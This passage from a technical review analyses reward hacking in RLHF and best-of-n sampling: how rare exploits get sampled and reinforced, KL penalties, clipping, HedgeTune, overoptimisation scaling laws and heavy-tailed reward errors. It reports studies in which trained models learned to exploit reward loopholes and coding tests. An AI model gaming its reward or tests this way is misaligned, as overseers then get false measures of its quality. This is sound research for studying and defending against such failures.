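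The advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a learned reward model, the true value levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the highest true value. A reward model with high variance brings a policy to a strong response sooner, even if its scores are inaccurate.

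Multiplying every score by a constant also raises the variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this did not change their results. They suggest that when the variance is low, noise dominates gradients estimated from samples, and rescaling amplifies the noise along with the signal.

### An exploit has to be drawn before training can reinforce it

The calculations so far used exact gradients, which account for every possible answer. In practice, training samples a limited number of answers from the policy, and the reward model scores only those. An exploit that is never sampled gets no score, so training cannot reinforce it directly.

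If an exploit has probability p, N independent draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, or about exp(−Np). If p is one in a million, 100,000 draws miss the exploit about 90% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability would take about three million draws.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much discovery a run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which the usual tool, such as a key for a chest, sometimes stops working. After two failures it is usually better to switch to another tool, and they controlled how often the training games included that switch. They then ran GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, with no KL penalty and a reward only for solving the puzzle.

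Most of the 210 runs learned to switch either for all nine tested rules (53 runs) or for none (138 runs), while 19 learned to switch for some. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the training games, 21 of 30 runs learned it for most of the rules. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs did, and training reduced the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half.

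The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups of attempts containing at least one successful switch, calculated from the model before training. Runs had a one-in-ten chance of learning it when this number was about 10, an even chance at 35 and a nine-in-ten chance at 80. The total number of attempts was a worse predictor, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

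The switch is a useful skill here, but the training algorithm responds only to reward, so it would treat a rewarded exploit the same way. The figure of 35 groups is specific to this puzzle world, to models of at most 85 million parameters, and to an all-or-nothing reward, where a group of failures provides no learning signal. The successes could come from different rules, and in one run the switch spread to a rule on which the policy had never used it. A trick that works on many prompts, such as padding, therefore has many more chances to be discovered than an exploit tied to one prompt.

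Graded scores can help a policy reach answers it would never have sampled at first. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that training on sparse rewards fails when the initial model cannot sample the target behaviour, but that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach it. A learned reward model gives every answer a graded score. If each small increase in length raises that score, for example, a policy can move in stages towards extremely long answers.

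*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a little prior exposure to a hack can make models much more likely to learn it. The paper trained eight language models by reinforcement learning on a reward with a loophole, and only two learned to exploit it unaided. It then fine-tuned models on data containing some examples of the hack before training them again. These models still began with hacking rates near zero, but they took up the hack within 100 steps, and in two of them the rate peaked at 80–90%. A near-zero hacking rate before training is therefore weak evidence of safety.

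The starting policy can also affect how common an exploit becomes. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), two models with different character training rarely hacked a coding test at first. After training that rewarded hacking, their hacking rates were 52% and 13%.

### Clipping, exploration bonuses and reference resets

PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch of answers, weighting each answer by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. *Clipping* removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a set range. With an upper limit of 1.2, a batch gives no incentive to raise an answer's probability by more than 20%. If an exploit appeared in every batch and its probability rose by 20% each time, it would need about 35 batches to grow from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, or about 72 if it started at one in a million.

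Clipping only slows the response. Huang, Jiang and colleagues find that it limits the noise from large ratios, while the KL penalty determines the target policy. Clipping has no effect when each batch gets a single gradient step, as in the puzzle experiments, because the ratio is then exactly 1.

An *exploration bonus* raises the scores of answers the policy has seldom tried, so the policy samples them more often. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, show that a common way of adding such a bonus fails, because under the usual KL penalty it yields the same set of policies as no bonus, and under several other penalties it favours answers that were already common. They propose a corrected bonus and report that it increases sampling of answers the reference policy rarely gives. A working bonus would uncover rare good answers sooner, but also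 rare exploits. In iterated RLHF, people may then compare those exploits with better answers and correct the scores, but a frozen reward model will keep rewarding them.

Periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one also helps training reach rare answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that resets combined with a strong penalty at each stage prevent coverage collapse. For a simplified version of PPO and policies built on fixed features, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best score then grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. Resets can therefore also remove the delay that protected users from a rare, top-scoring exploit.

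### How long current runs last

Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly run policy gradient for only a few epochs in RLHF, partly because the true value can start to fall. Their own main runs lasted six epochs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports RLHF runs of 1,500 steps on a summarisation task with Pythia 1B. The runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* lasted 300 steps, and those of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues lasted 200. These are research runs on fairly small models, so they are weak evidence of how long the largest developers train.

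Longer runs strengthen the response and make discovery more likely. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave runs on the 1-in-232 switch four or eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 learned it. Continuing one run also worked better than dividing the same budget among restarts. One long run learned the switch in 9 of 10 cases, while at least one of eight short runs from the initial model learned it in 3 of 10.

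*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a KL penalty as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a bad score without fixing the score. A short training run does the same. If each step draws 512 answers, a 200-step run has an even chance of drawing an exploit whose probability per answer stays constant at about one in 148,000. A 1,500-step run has an even chance of drawing one whose probability is about one in 1.1 million.

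## Best-of-n sampling as a response to rank

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. It requires no training, and the response is soft because the sample may not include the highest-scoring of all possible answers.

### The distribution of the best answer

The best of n answers scores at most s only if all n of them do. If a single answer from the reference policy scores at most s with probability F(s), this happens with probability F(s)^n. In the example, all n answers are ordinary with probability 0.9^n, and the sample contains no exploit with probability 0.999^n. The user therefore receives

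- an ordinary answer with probability 0.9^n
- a good answer with probability 0.999^n − 0.9^n
- an exploit with probability 1 − 0.999^n

and the average true value is 2 · 0.999^n − 0.9^n − 1.

| n | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average score | Average true value | KL divergence (nats) | ln n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.340 | 0.004 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
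| 16 | 0.185 | 0.799 | 0.016 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.937 | 0.062 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 2.35 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 0.000 | 0.774 | 0.226 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 1.63 | −0.26 | 4.56 | 5.91 |

The true value peaks at 0.91 when n is 38, well above the 0.485 achieved with the best KL penalty. Each extra draw cuts the chance of an ordinary answer by a tenth but adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an exploit, so ordinary answers have almost disappeared before exploits become common. Exploits become more likely than good answers at n = 693.

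### The KL bound and when it is exact

The last column of the table is a standard bound on how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy. To derive it, give each answer a percentile u, the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability density at percentile u by n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers:

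KL = ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n over the best of n answers. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) credit the bound to Beirami and colleagues, who proved it for a finite set of answers with distinct scores, and to Mroueh, who relaxed that condition.

The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that no single answer or group of tied answers has appreciable probability. Ties lower the divergence, because best-of-n cannot favour one tied answer over another, and the formula is then only an upper bound. The example has only three scores, so the actual divergence at n = 64 is 2.35 nats, below the bound of 3.17. The bound should be nearly exact at moderate n for long answers, which rarely repeat or tie, but it can be far too high for yes-or-no questions.

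The KL divergence from the reference policy grows slowly with n. It is at most 5.2 nats for best-of-512, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws.

### Only the order of the scores matters

Best-of-n uses the scores only to find the highest, so any change that preserves their order doesn't change which response it picks. Doubling every score, which raised the share of exploits from 3% to 32% under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, leaves the share under best-of-n unchanged.

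The size of the exploit's lead over a good answer also doesn't matter. At n = 64, the user receives an exploit 6.2% of the time whether its score is 1.01, 2 or 1,000. If the exploit ties with a good answer at 1 and the developer breaks ties at random, the share falls to 1.0%. If the exploit scores 0.99, the share falls to about one in 11,500, because an exploit is then selected only if the sample contains no good answer. Lowering an exploit's score therefore helps only if it removes the lead entirely.

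Rarity, however, protects much better under best-of-n than under a KL penalty. An exploit that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many draws to overtake good answers, and one with a reference probability of one in a billion would need about 693 million. Under a KL penalty, making the exploit that rare only raises the value of 1/β at which it overtakes good answers from 4.6 to about 18.

### Why equal KL divergence does not mean equal exploitation

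Researchers often compare optimisation methods at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. A KL-penalised policy with 1/β of about 3.8 has the same divergence as best-of-64 but produces exploits more than four times as often.

| At 2.35 nats | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 0.1% | 93.7% | 6.2% | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| KL penalty | 12.5% | 60.6% | 26.9% | 1.14 | 0.34 |

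The KL-penalised policy has the highest average score of any policy at that distance. It gets this score by making exploits 269 times as likely as they are under the reference policy, though it also keeps more ordinary answers. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, because the answer has only n chances to enter the sample. At n = 64, this caps the share of exploits at 6.4%. Raising the score efficiently helps when the scores are right, but here the exploit has the highest score.

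The gap narrows but does not close when the two methods are matched on average score instead. Best-of-155 also averages 1.14, and it returns an exploit 14% of the time.

The KL divergence of best-of-n can also change without changing how often it produces exploits. Suppose the reward model gave slightly different scores to answers of the same kind, without changing the order of the three kinds. Best-of-64 would then choose among good answers by these differences, and its divergence would rise to the full 3.17 nats. It would still produce exploits 6.2% of the time, whereas a KL-penalised policy with the same divergence would produce them about 41% of the time.

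These differences come from the sizes of the scores. If the developer replaced each of these slightly varied scores with its percentile before training, a KL-penalised policy with 1/β = 64 would also give exploits about 6% of the time. The two methods behave almost identically on percentile scores. For example, best-of-2 has a divergence only 0.02 nats higher than the KL-penalised policy with the same average percentile.

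Best-of-n protects against rare but enormous scoring errors, but a KL penalty is safer when the errors are small and near the top of the ranking. If the exploit scored only 0.01 points above the good answer, a KL-penalised policy with 1/β of 3.8 would give exploits less than 1% of the time, while best-of-64 would still give them 6.2% of the time.

### Rank-based responses in zero-sum games

Game theorists have studied responses that depend only on how the options rank, because a leader can plan against them more easily. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) considers a fully rational leader and a follower who gives a quantal response. The leader's best commitment against such a follower is a *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium*.

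This commitment is generally hard to find. In *regret matching*, a standard learning method, the leader repeatedly shifts towards actions that would have done better against the follower's past responses. In tests on more than 20,000 games, the method settled on a best reply to the follower's current behaviour, which does not account for how the follower would react to a different commitment. In one game, the method earned the leader 1.637, slightly less than the 1.644 she would have earned with an ordinary Nash equilibrium strategy.

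Milec and colleagues prove that regret matching does find the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium in a zero-sum game if the follower's response depends only on the order of its expected payoffs. One such follower chooses its best option half the time, its second-best 30% of the time and the others equally often. The proof relies on a condition called a *pretty-good response*:

u(σ, f(σ)) ≥ u(σ, f(σ′)) for all σ and σ′

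Here σ and σ′ are commitments by the leader, f is the follower's response and u is the follower's payoff. The condition requires that, under the leader's actual commitment, the follower's response give the follower at least as high a payoff as the response it would make to any other commitment.

Their proof also assumes that the follower chooses higher-ranked options at least as often as lower-ranked ones. Best-of-n can violate this assumption because the reference policy is not uniform. In the example, best-of-n with n = 4 still produces ordinary answers 66% of the time and exploits only 0.4% of the time.

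Best-of-n nevertheless satisfies the condition itself. When the follower responds to σ, it picks the option with the highest payoff under σ from the n it has drawn. If it had responded to σ′ with the same draw, it would have picked one of the same n options, whose payoff under σ cannot be higher. Averaging over all possible draws gives the inequality for any reference policy.

A KL-penalised policy fails the condition. In the example, at β = 0.5, its average score is 0.50, but responding to a reward model with doubled scores would raise its average on the original scores to 1.22. Milec and colleagues prove that logit responses, and other responses that weight options by an increasing function of payoff, fail the condition in general.

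The convergence result still does not apply to RLHF, because it requires a zero-sum game. In RLHF, the reward designer and the policy both gain when a good answer receives a high score.

Planning for a soft follower is also risky if the follower turns out to be fully rational. Milec and colleagues tested this on Goofspiel, a bidding card game, in a version with almost 100 million possible histories. Against a softly responding opponent, their best method gained 2.41 above the value of the game, while an approximate Nash strategy gained 1.19. But a fully rational opponent could take 3.85 from their method and only 0.12 from the Nash strategy.

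### Softening the choice among n answers

*Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and then chooses among them at random, giving each a weight of exp(λr). With λ = 0 it reproduces the reference policy, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. If λ stays fixed while n grows, it approaches the KL-penalised policy with β = 1/λ. An exploit still has to enter the sample, so soft best-of-64 gives an exploit at most 6.2% of the time, whatever the value of λ. Aminian and colleagues bound its KL divergence by

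ln[n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−λR))]

for scores between 0 and R. The bound is zero at λ = 0 and rises to ln n, which is looser than the bound for best-of-n itself.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a different variant called *Best-of-Poisson*. It draws 1 + k answers, where k is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. Its only setting, μ, can be adjusted continuously. When scores are percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

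Khalaf and colleagues describe Best-of-Poisson as an approximation to RLHF that needs no training. The description is accurate only if RLHF also optimises percentiles. In the example, Best-of-Poisson with μ = 63, an average of 64 draws, returns an exploit 6.2% of the time. This is the same rate as best-of-64 and far below the 27% for the KL-penalised policy trained on the raw scores.

### Choosing n with HedgeTune

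Khalaf and colleagues also give an algorithm, *HedgeTune*, for choosing the setting of any of these methods. It takes a calibration set of answers with both scores and true values, converts the scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which the average true value stops rising. For best-of-n, it solves

∫ v(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

with u running from 0 to 1 and v(u) the true value at percentile u. In the example the solution is n = 38.

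HedgeTune's calibration set must contain the exploits. A set of 1,000 answers from the reference policy would contain none of them 37% of the time, and the data would then provide no reason to limit n.

The method also relies on a theorem in the same paper that, for any bounded true reward, the average true value has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem is too broad. If the example also includes a fourth kind of answer, with a reference probability of one in a million, a score of 3 and a true value of 1, the average true value rises to 0.91 at n = 38, falls to −0.98 at n = 10,000 and climbs to nearly 1 at n = 10 million. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. For best-of-n, the average does have a single peak if true value first rises and then falls with the percentile, as in the original example.

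In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a small Pythia model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They then corrupted the scores of the top 5% so that better summaries in that group scored lower. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

A second experiment used reward models that had learned their errors from data. The researchers trained models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model labeled the comparisons, and its scores served as the true reward. True reward fell more sharply at high n when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where best-of-n rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak and stayed almost level as n grew. Softening therefore protected against choosing too large an n, but a smaller n would have reached the same peak with fewer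 draws. In some runs the scores were misleading even at small n, and the best choice was n = 1.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Aminian and colleagues bound the *regret* of best-of-n, meaning how far its average true value falls below the best possible. Their bound is

√ε (√C_r + √C_v) + 2R √(½ ln(1 + (C_r − 1)/n))

where ε is the square of the largest scoring error and R is the highest possible score. C_r is 1 divided by the reference probability of the top-scored answers, and C_v is the same quantity for the truly best answers. More draws shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged.

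The guarantee is very weak when a rare answer has a large error. In the example, the largest error is 3, C_r is 1,000 and C_v is about 10, so the first term alone is about 104, even though the regret can never exceed 2.

The regret bound for soft best-of-n uses a weighted average of the squared errors instead of the largest one, and adds a term, ln(C_v)/λ. With unlimited draws and the best λ, the bound in the example falls to about 15. Aminian and colleagues identify conditions under which soft best-of-n has a smaller upper bound on regret than ordinary best-of-n, though its actual regret may not be smaller.

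Their experiment provides more direct evidence. They sampled answers from OLMo-2 1B to prompts designed to expose safety weaknesses, and used a language model judge to supply the true values. With a weak reward model, Beaver 7B, performance fell at large n, and softening the choice reduced the fall.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach changes the ranking. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of answers that look unlike the policy's usual output. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract the network's prediction error, times a chosen weight, from the score. This error tends to be larger on unfamiliar answers.

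Best-of-n responds only to rank, so a penalty applied only to exploits has to exceed their lead in reward to have an effect. In the example, a penalty of 0.9 would have no effect, while a penalty of 1.1 would almost eliminate exploits.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with n from 1 to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each cell below gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

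| Benchmark | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered 9.6 percentage points of accuracy at n = 512. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares the combined method at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, but the combined method's accuracy fell 1.5 points after its peak.

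On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model's ranking hurt results on both, especially on BigBench-Hard. But familiarity is only a rough substitute for quality, and penalizing unfamiliar answers could reject an excellent but unusual one.

Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but gave lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%) than smaller ones (81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer identifies them.

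### The size of n in practice

Khalaf and colleagues used n up to 1,000 in their synthetic experiment, about twice the maximum that Yu and colleagues tried. Researchers choose such ranges to make the decline visible, so the ranges are weak evidence of what developers use in products. The compute required discourages a large n, since every answer a user receives takes n generations. At n = 512, the policy in the example returns an exploit 40% of the time and has a true value of 0.20.

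Developers can avoid sampling n answers to every prompt by fine-tuning a model on best-of-n answers. Aminian and colleagues note that Llama 2's training included this step. If the fine-tuned model reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly, applying best-of-n to it is equivalent to a single round with the two values of n multiplied together. For example, 38 is the ideal n for the original policy, but two rounds of best-of-38 amount to best-of-1,444, which has a true value of −0.53.

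## How exploitation grows with the strength of the response

A policy that fully best-responds to a reward model either exploits it fully or not at all. Under a soft response, exploitation grows gradually as the response strengthens, and its growth depends on how large the scoring errors, r − v, can become.

Suppose all the errors lie within a range of width B. A policy at a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy can then gain at most B√(K/2) in average score from errors alone. In the example B is 3, so a policy 0.01 nats away can gain at most 0.21 from errors. If its average score is no lower than the reference policy's, its true value is at most 0.21 lower. The true value therefore cannot fall far while the policy stays close to the reference, and in the example it rises before it falls. When a few errors are enormous, B is enormous too, and the limit is too loose to be useful.

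### Measuring the rise and fall

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human labellers, and its scores counted as the true value. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n.

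The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in average gold score with

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

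Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds for very small d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

The decline was more gradual with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every reward model size, while b shrank as the reward model grew. More labels also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the results, but training once on 8,000 improved them substantially. A larger policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

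These curves are averages, and results for single prompts are much less orderly. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top-scoring answer among 100 was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000 it was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model can also make errors, such as scoring the pothole answer above the sponge, but the experiments treat its scores as correct. They therefore miss any exploitation of mistakes that a reward model learns from its labels.

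PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same gold score. An exact KL-penalised maximiser would have moved less than best-of-n, since it has the highest average score of any policy at its distance. The PPO runs, most of which had no KL penalty, were therefore far from that maximiser. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence, although PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

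### A KL penalty compared with early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, a penalised run had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one but the same gold score. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, so it had the same effect on that score as stopping training early.

At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than policies stopped early, but no higher gold scores. In idealised mirror descent, the two methods give the same policy, which would explain the matching gold scores but not the different proxy scores. The penalty was therefore set to zero in the other experiments. The paper warns that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, most of which were left at their defaults, and PPO already restrains each update without an explicit penalty. The finding is a reason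 to doubt that a KL penalty improves on early stopping, but it comes from one setup with one size of policy and one size of reward model.

### What later experiments found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested direct preference optimisation and similar methods, measuring true value by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. True value rose and then fell in this setting too. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d, so these data do not show which of the two formulas is better.

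The best-of-n experiments by Aminian and colleagues and by Khalaf and colleagues also showed declines at large n. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) ran a similar test on two small Gemma models, with n up to 405 and a reward model built on Mistral 7B as the gold standard. Of the three reward models it compared, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen answers the highest proxy scores, but those answers had the lowest gold scores.

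Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the largest recent study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, from the Qwen3 family, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They applied best-of-n and exponential tilting, which approximates the KL-penalised policy π* by reweighting the sampled answers. They did not train a policy, so their results don't show how PPO or GRPO behaves on the way to π*.

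The highest gold score each proxy reached at any response strength rose very slowly with the number of comparisons M, roughly as √(ln M), with both methods. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% when a third of the labels were reversed. Plain ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

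Their theory explains where the square roots come from. If true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit in K holds for any policy, however good its reward model, and it gives the √KL that Gao and colleagues had observed. The limit in M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about the others. At best, the policy picks the finest of the compared answers that suit the prompt.

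Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in step with ln(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats. Their theorem does not show that exceeding this budget does harm. The reward model in their proof gives each answer the best estimate of its true value that the comparisons allow, and optimising such a score harder never lowers the expected true value. The theorem can therefore explain why expected true value levels off, but for it to fall, the reward model must score some answers higher than the evidence warrants.

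### How extreme scores defeat a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when some errors are extreme. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

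Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution. Their Theorem 1 states that any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean can be altered to have an arbitrarily high mean with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

The proof constructs the new distribution by choosing a high threshold t, raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t, and leaving the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold unchanged. This moves a probability of about c/t to scores above t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

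Take scores for which P(X > t) = t^(−2) for t above 1, and let c be 10.

| Threshold | Old chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 20 |

In the middle row, one answer in 1,000 now scores above 10,000, which adds at least 10 to the average. The average rises by 20 because the scores above 10,000 have a mean of 20,000. If the scores were normally distributed, 0.01 nats could raise the average by only about 0.14 standard deviations.

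Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which build an answer token by token. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an enormous average score and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Its answers differ from the reference policy's so rarely that its average true value barely changes, unless the true values also have extremes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

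The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A developer who caps the KL divergence at 0.01 nats could end up with the policy in the middle row, which still behaves normally 999 times in 1,000. A KL penalty can lead to a worse policy. Always giving answers that score above 10,000 requires a KL divergence of ln(100,000,000), or 18.4 nats. Even at β = 100 the penalty is only 1,840 points, so the policy gains far more by always giving such answers than by staying near the reference. If these answers are exploits and the scores have a finite maximum, the penalised policy gives almost nothing else, as a full best responder would. If the scores have no maximum, Z in the formula for π* is infinite at every β, and there is no best policy.

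Extreme errors can also erase the gains from best-of-n, even though it depends only on how answers rank. In Theorem 5, Kwa and colleagues keep only answers that score above a threshold. They assume that errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the remaining answers returns to that of the reference policy, because an extreme score almost always reflects an extreme error. Best-of-n amounts to a mixture of such thresholds, which rise with n, so its average true value also returns to that of the reference policy.

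### When errors are light-tailed and independent

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues gives the opposite result. If errors are independent of true values, both are light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, then the true value of the KL-penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The printed proof assumes its conclusion in the last step, but the result follows directly from the formula for π*. The score is v plus an error x, so each answer's weight splits into two factors:

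exp(r/β) = exp(v/β) · exp(x/β)

If errors are independent of true values, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of v. The policy favours high true values exactly as if the scores were right, and the errors only add KL divergence. The argument requires both factors to have finite averages at every β, which rules out exponential tails even though the paper counts them as light.

The weak assumption is that the error is independent of the true value. In the three-answer example, the error is bounded, so its tail is as light as possible, but the true value still falls because the error is in an answer with low true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same dependence explains the falls that Gao and colleagues observed, because the reward models in their own tests appeared to be light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had reached a similar view. If the only error were independent,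 normally distributed noise, and true values were also normal, the expected true value would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. They attribute the fall to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Errors that average zero at every level of true value do not guarantee that true value keeps growing under stronger selection either. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and scores are exact except that answers with true values between −1 and 1 also receive normal noise with a variance of 4. Nearly all the highest scores then come from answers in this middle range that received large positive noise. As selection strengthens, their average true value approaches 1, because answers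 at the top of the range need less noise to reach a high score. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as 0.

### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a reference policy.

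Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the paper also reports a search for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The best one found scored about 2.2, against an average of about −0.3, but its probability under Llama 2-chat was e^(−1340). A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference policy and would raise the average score by only 0.026. A policy at the same distance could instead give only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the reference policy's answers.

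This is good evidence that this particular sequence poses no threat under a KL penalty, but much weaker evidence about the tail as a whole. The search maximised the score and ignored probability, whereas a dangerous exploit has to be both high-scoring and reasonably likely. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

Later measurements also suggest that rewards for ordinary answers often lack a heavy upper tail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. Aouad and colleagues plotted their gold model's scores for four prompts, and in all four distributions the longer tail was on the low side, where it cannot inflate a policy's score.

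Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model without converting them to text. Such attacks can earn high scores with nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a noticeably heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Theorem 1's condition concerns answers from the reference policy, so this result does not meet it, but it does show that light tails before training do not guarantee light tails among the answers that training reaches.

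### Whether other penalties close the gap

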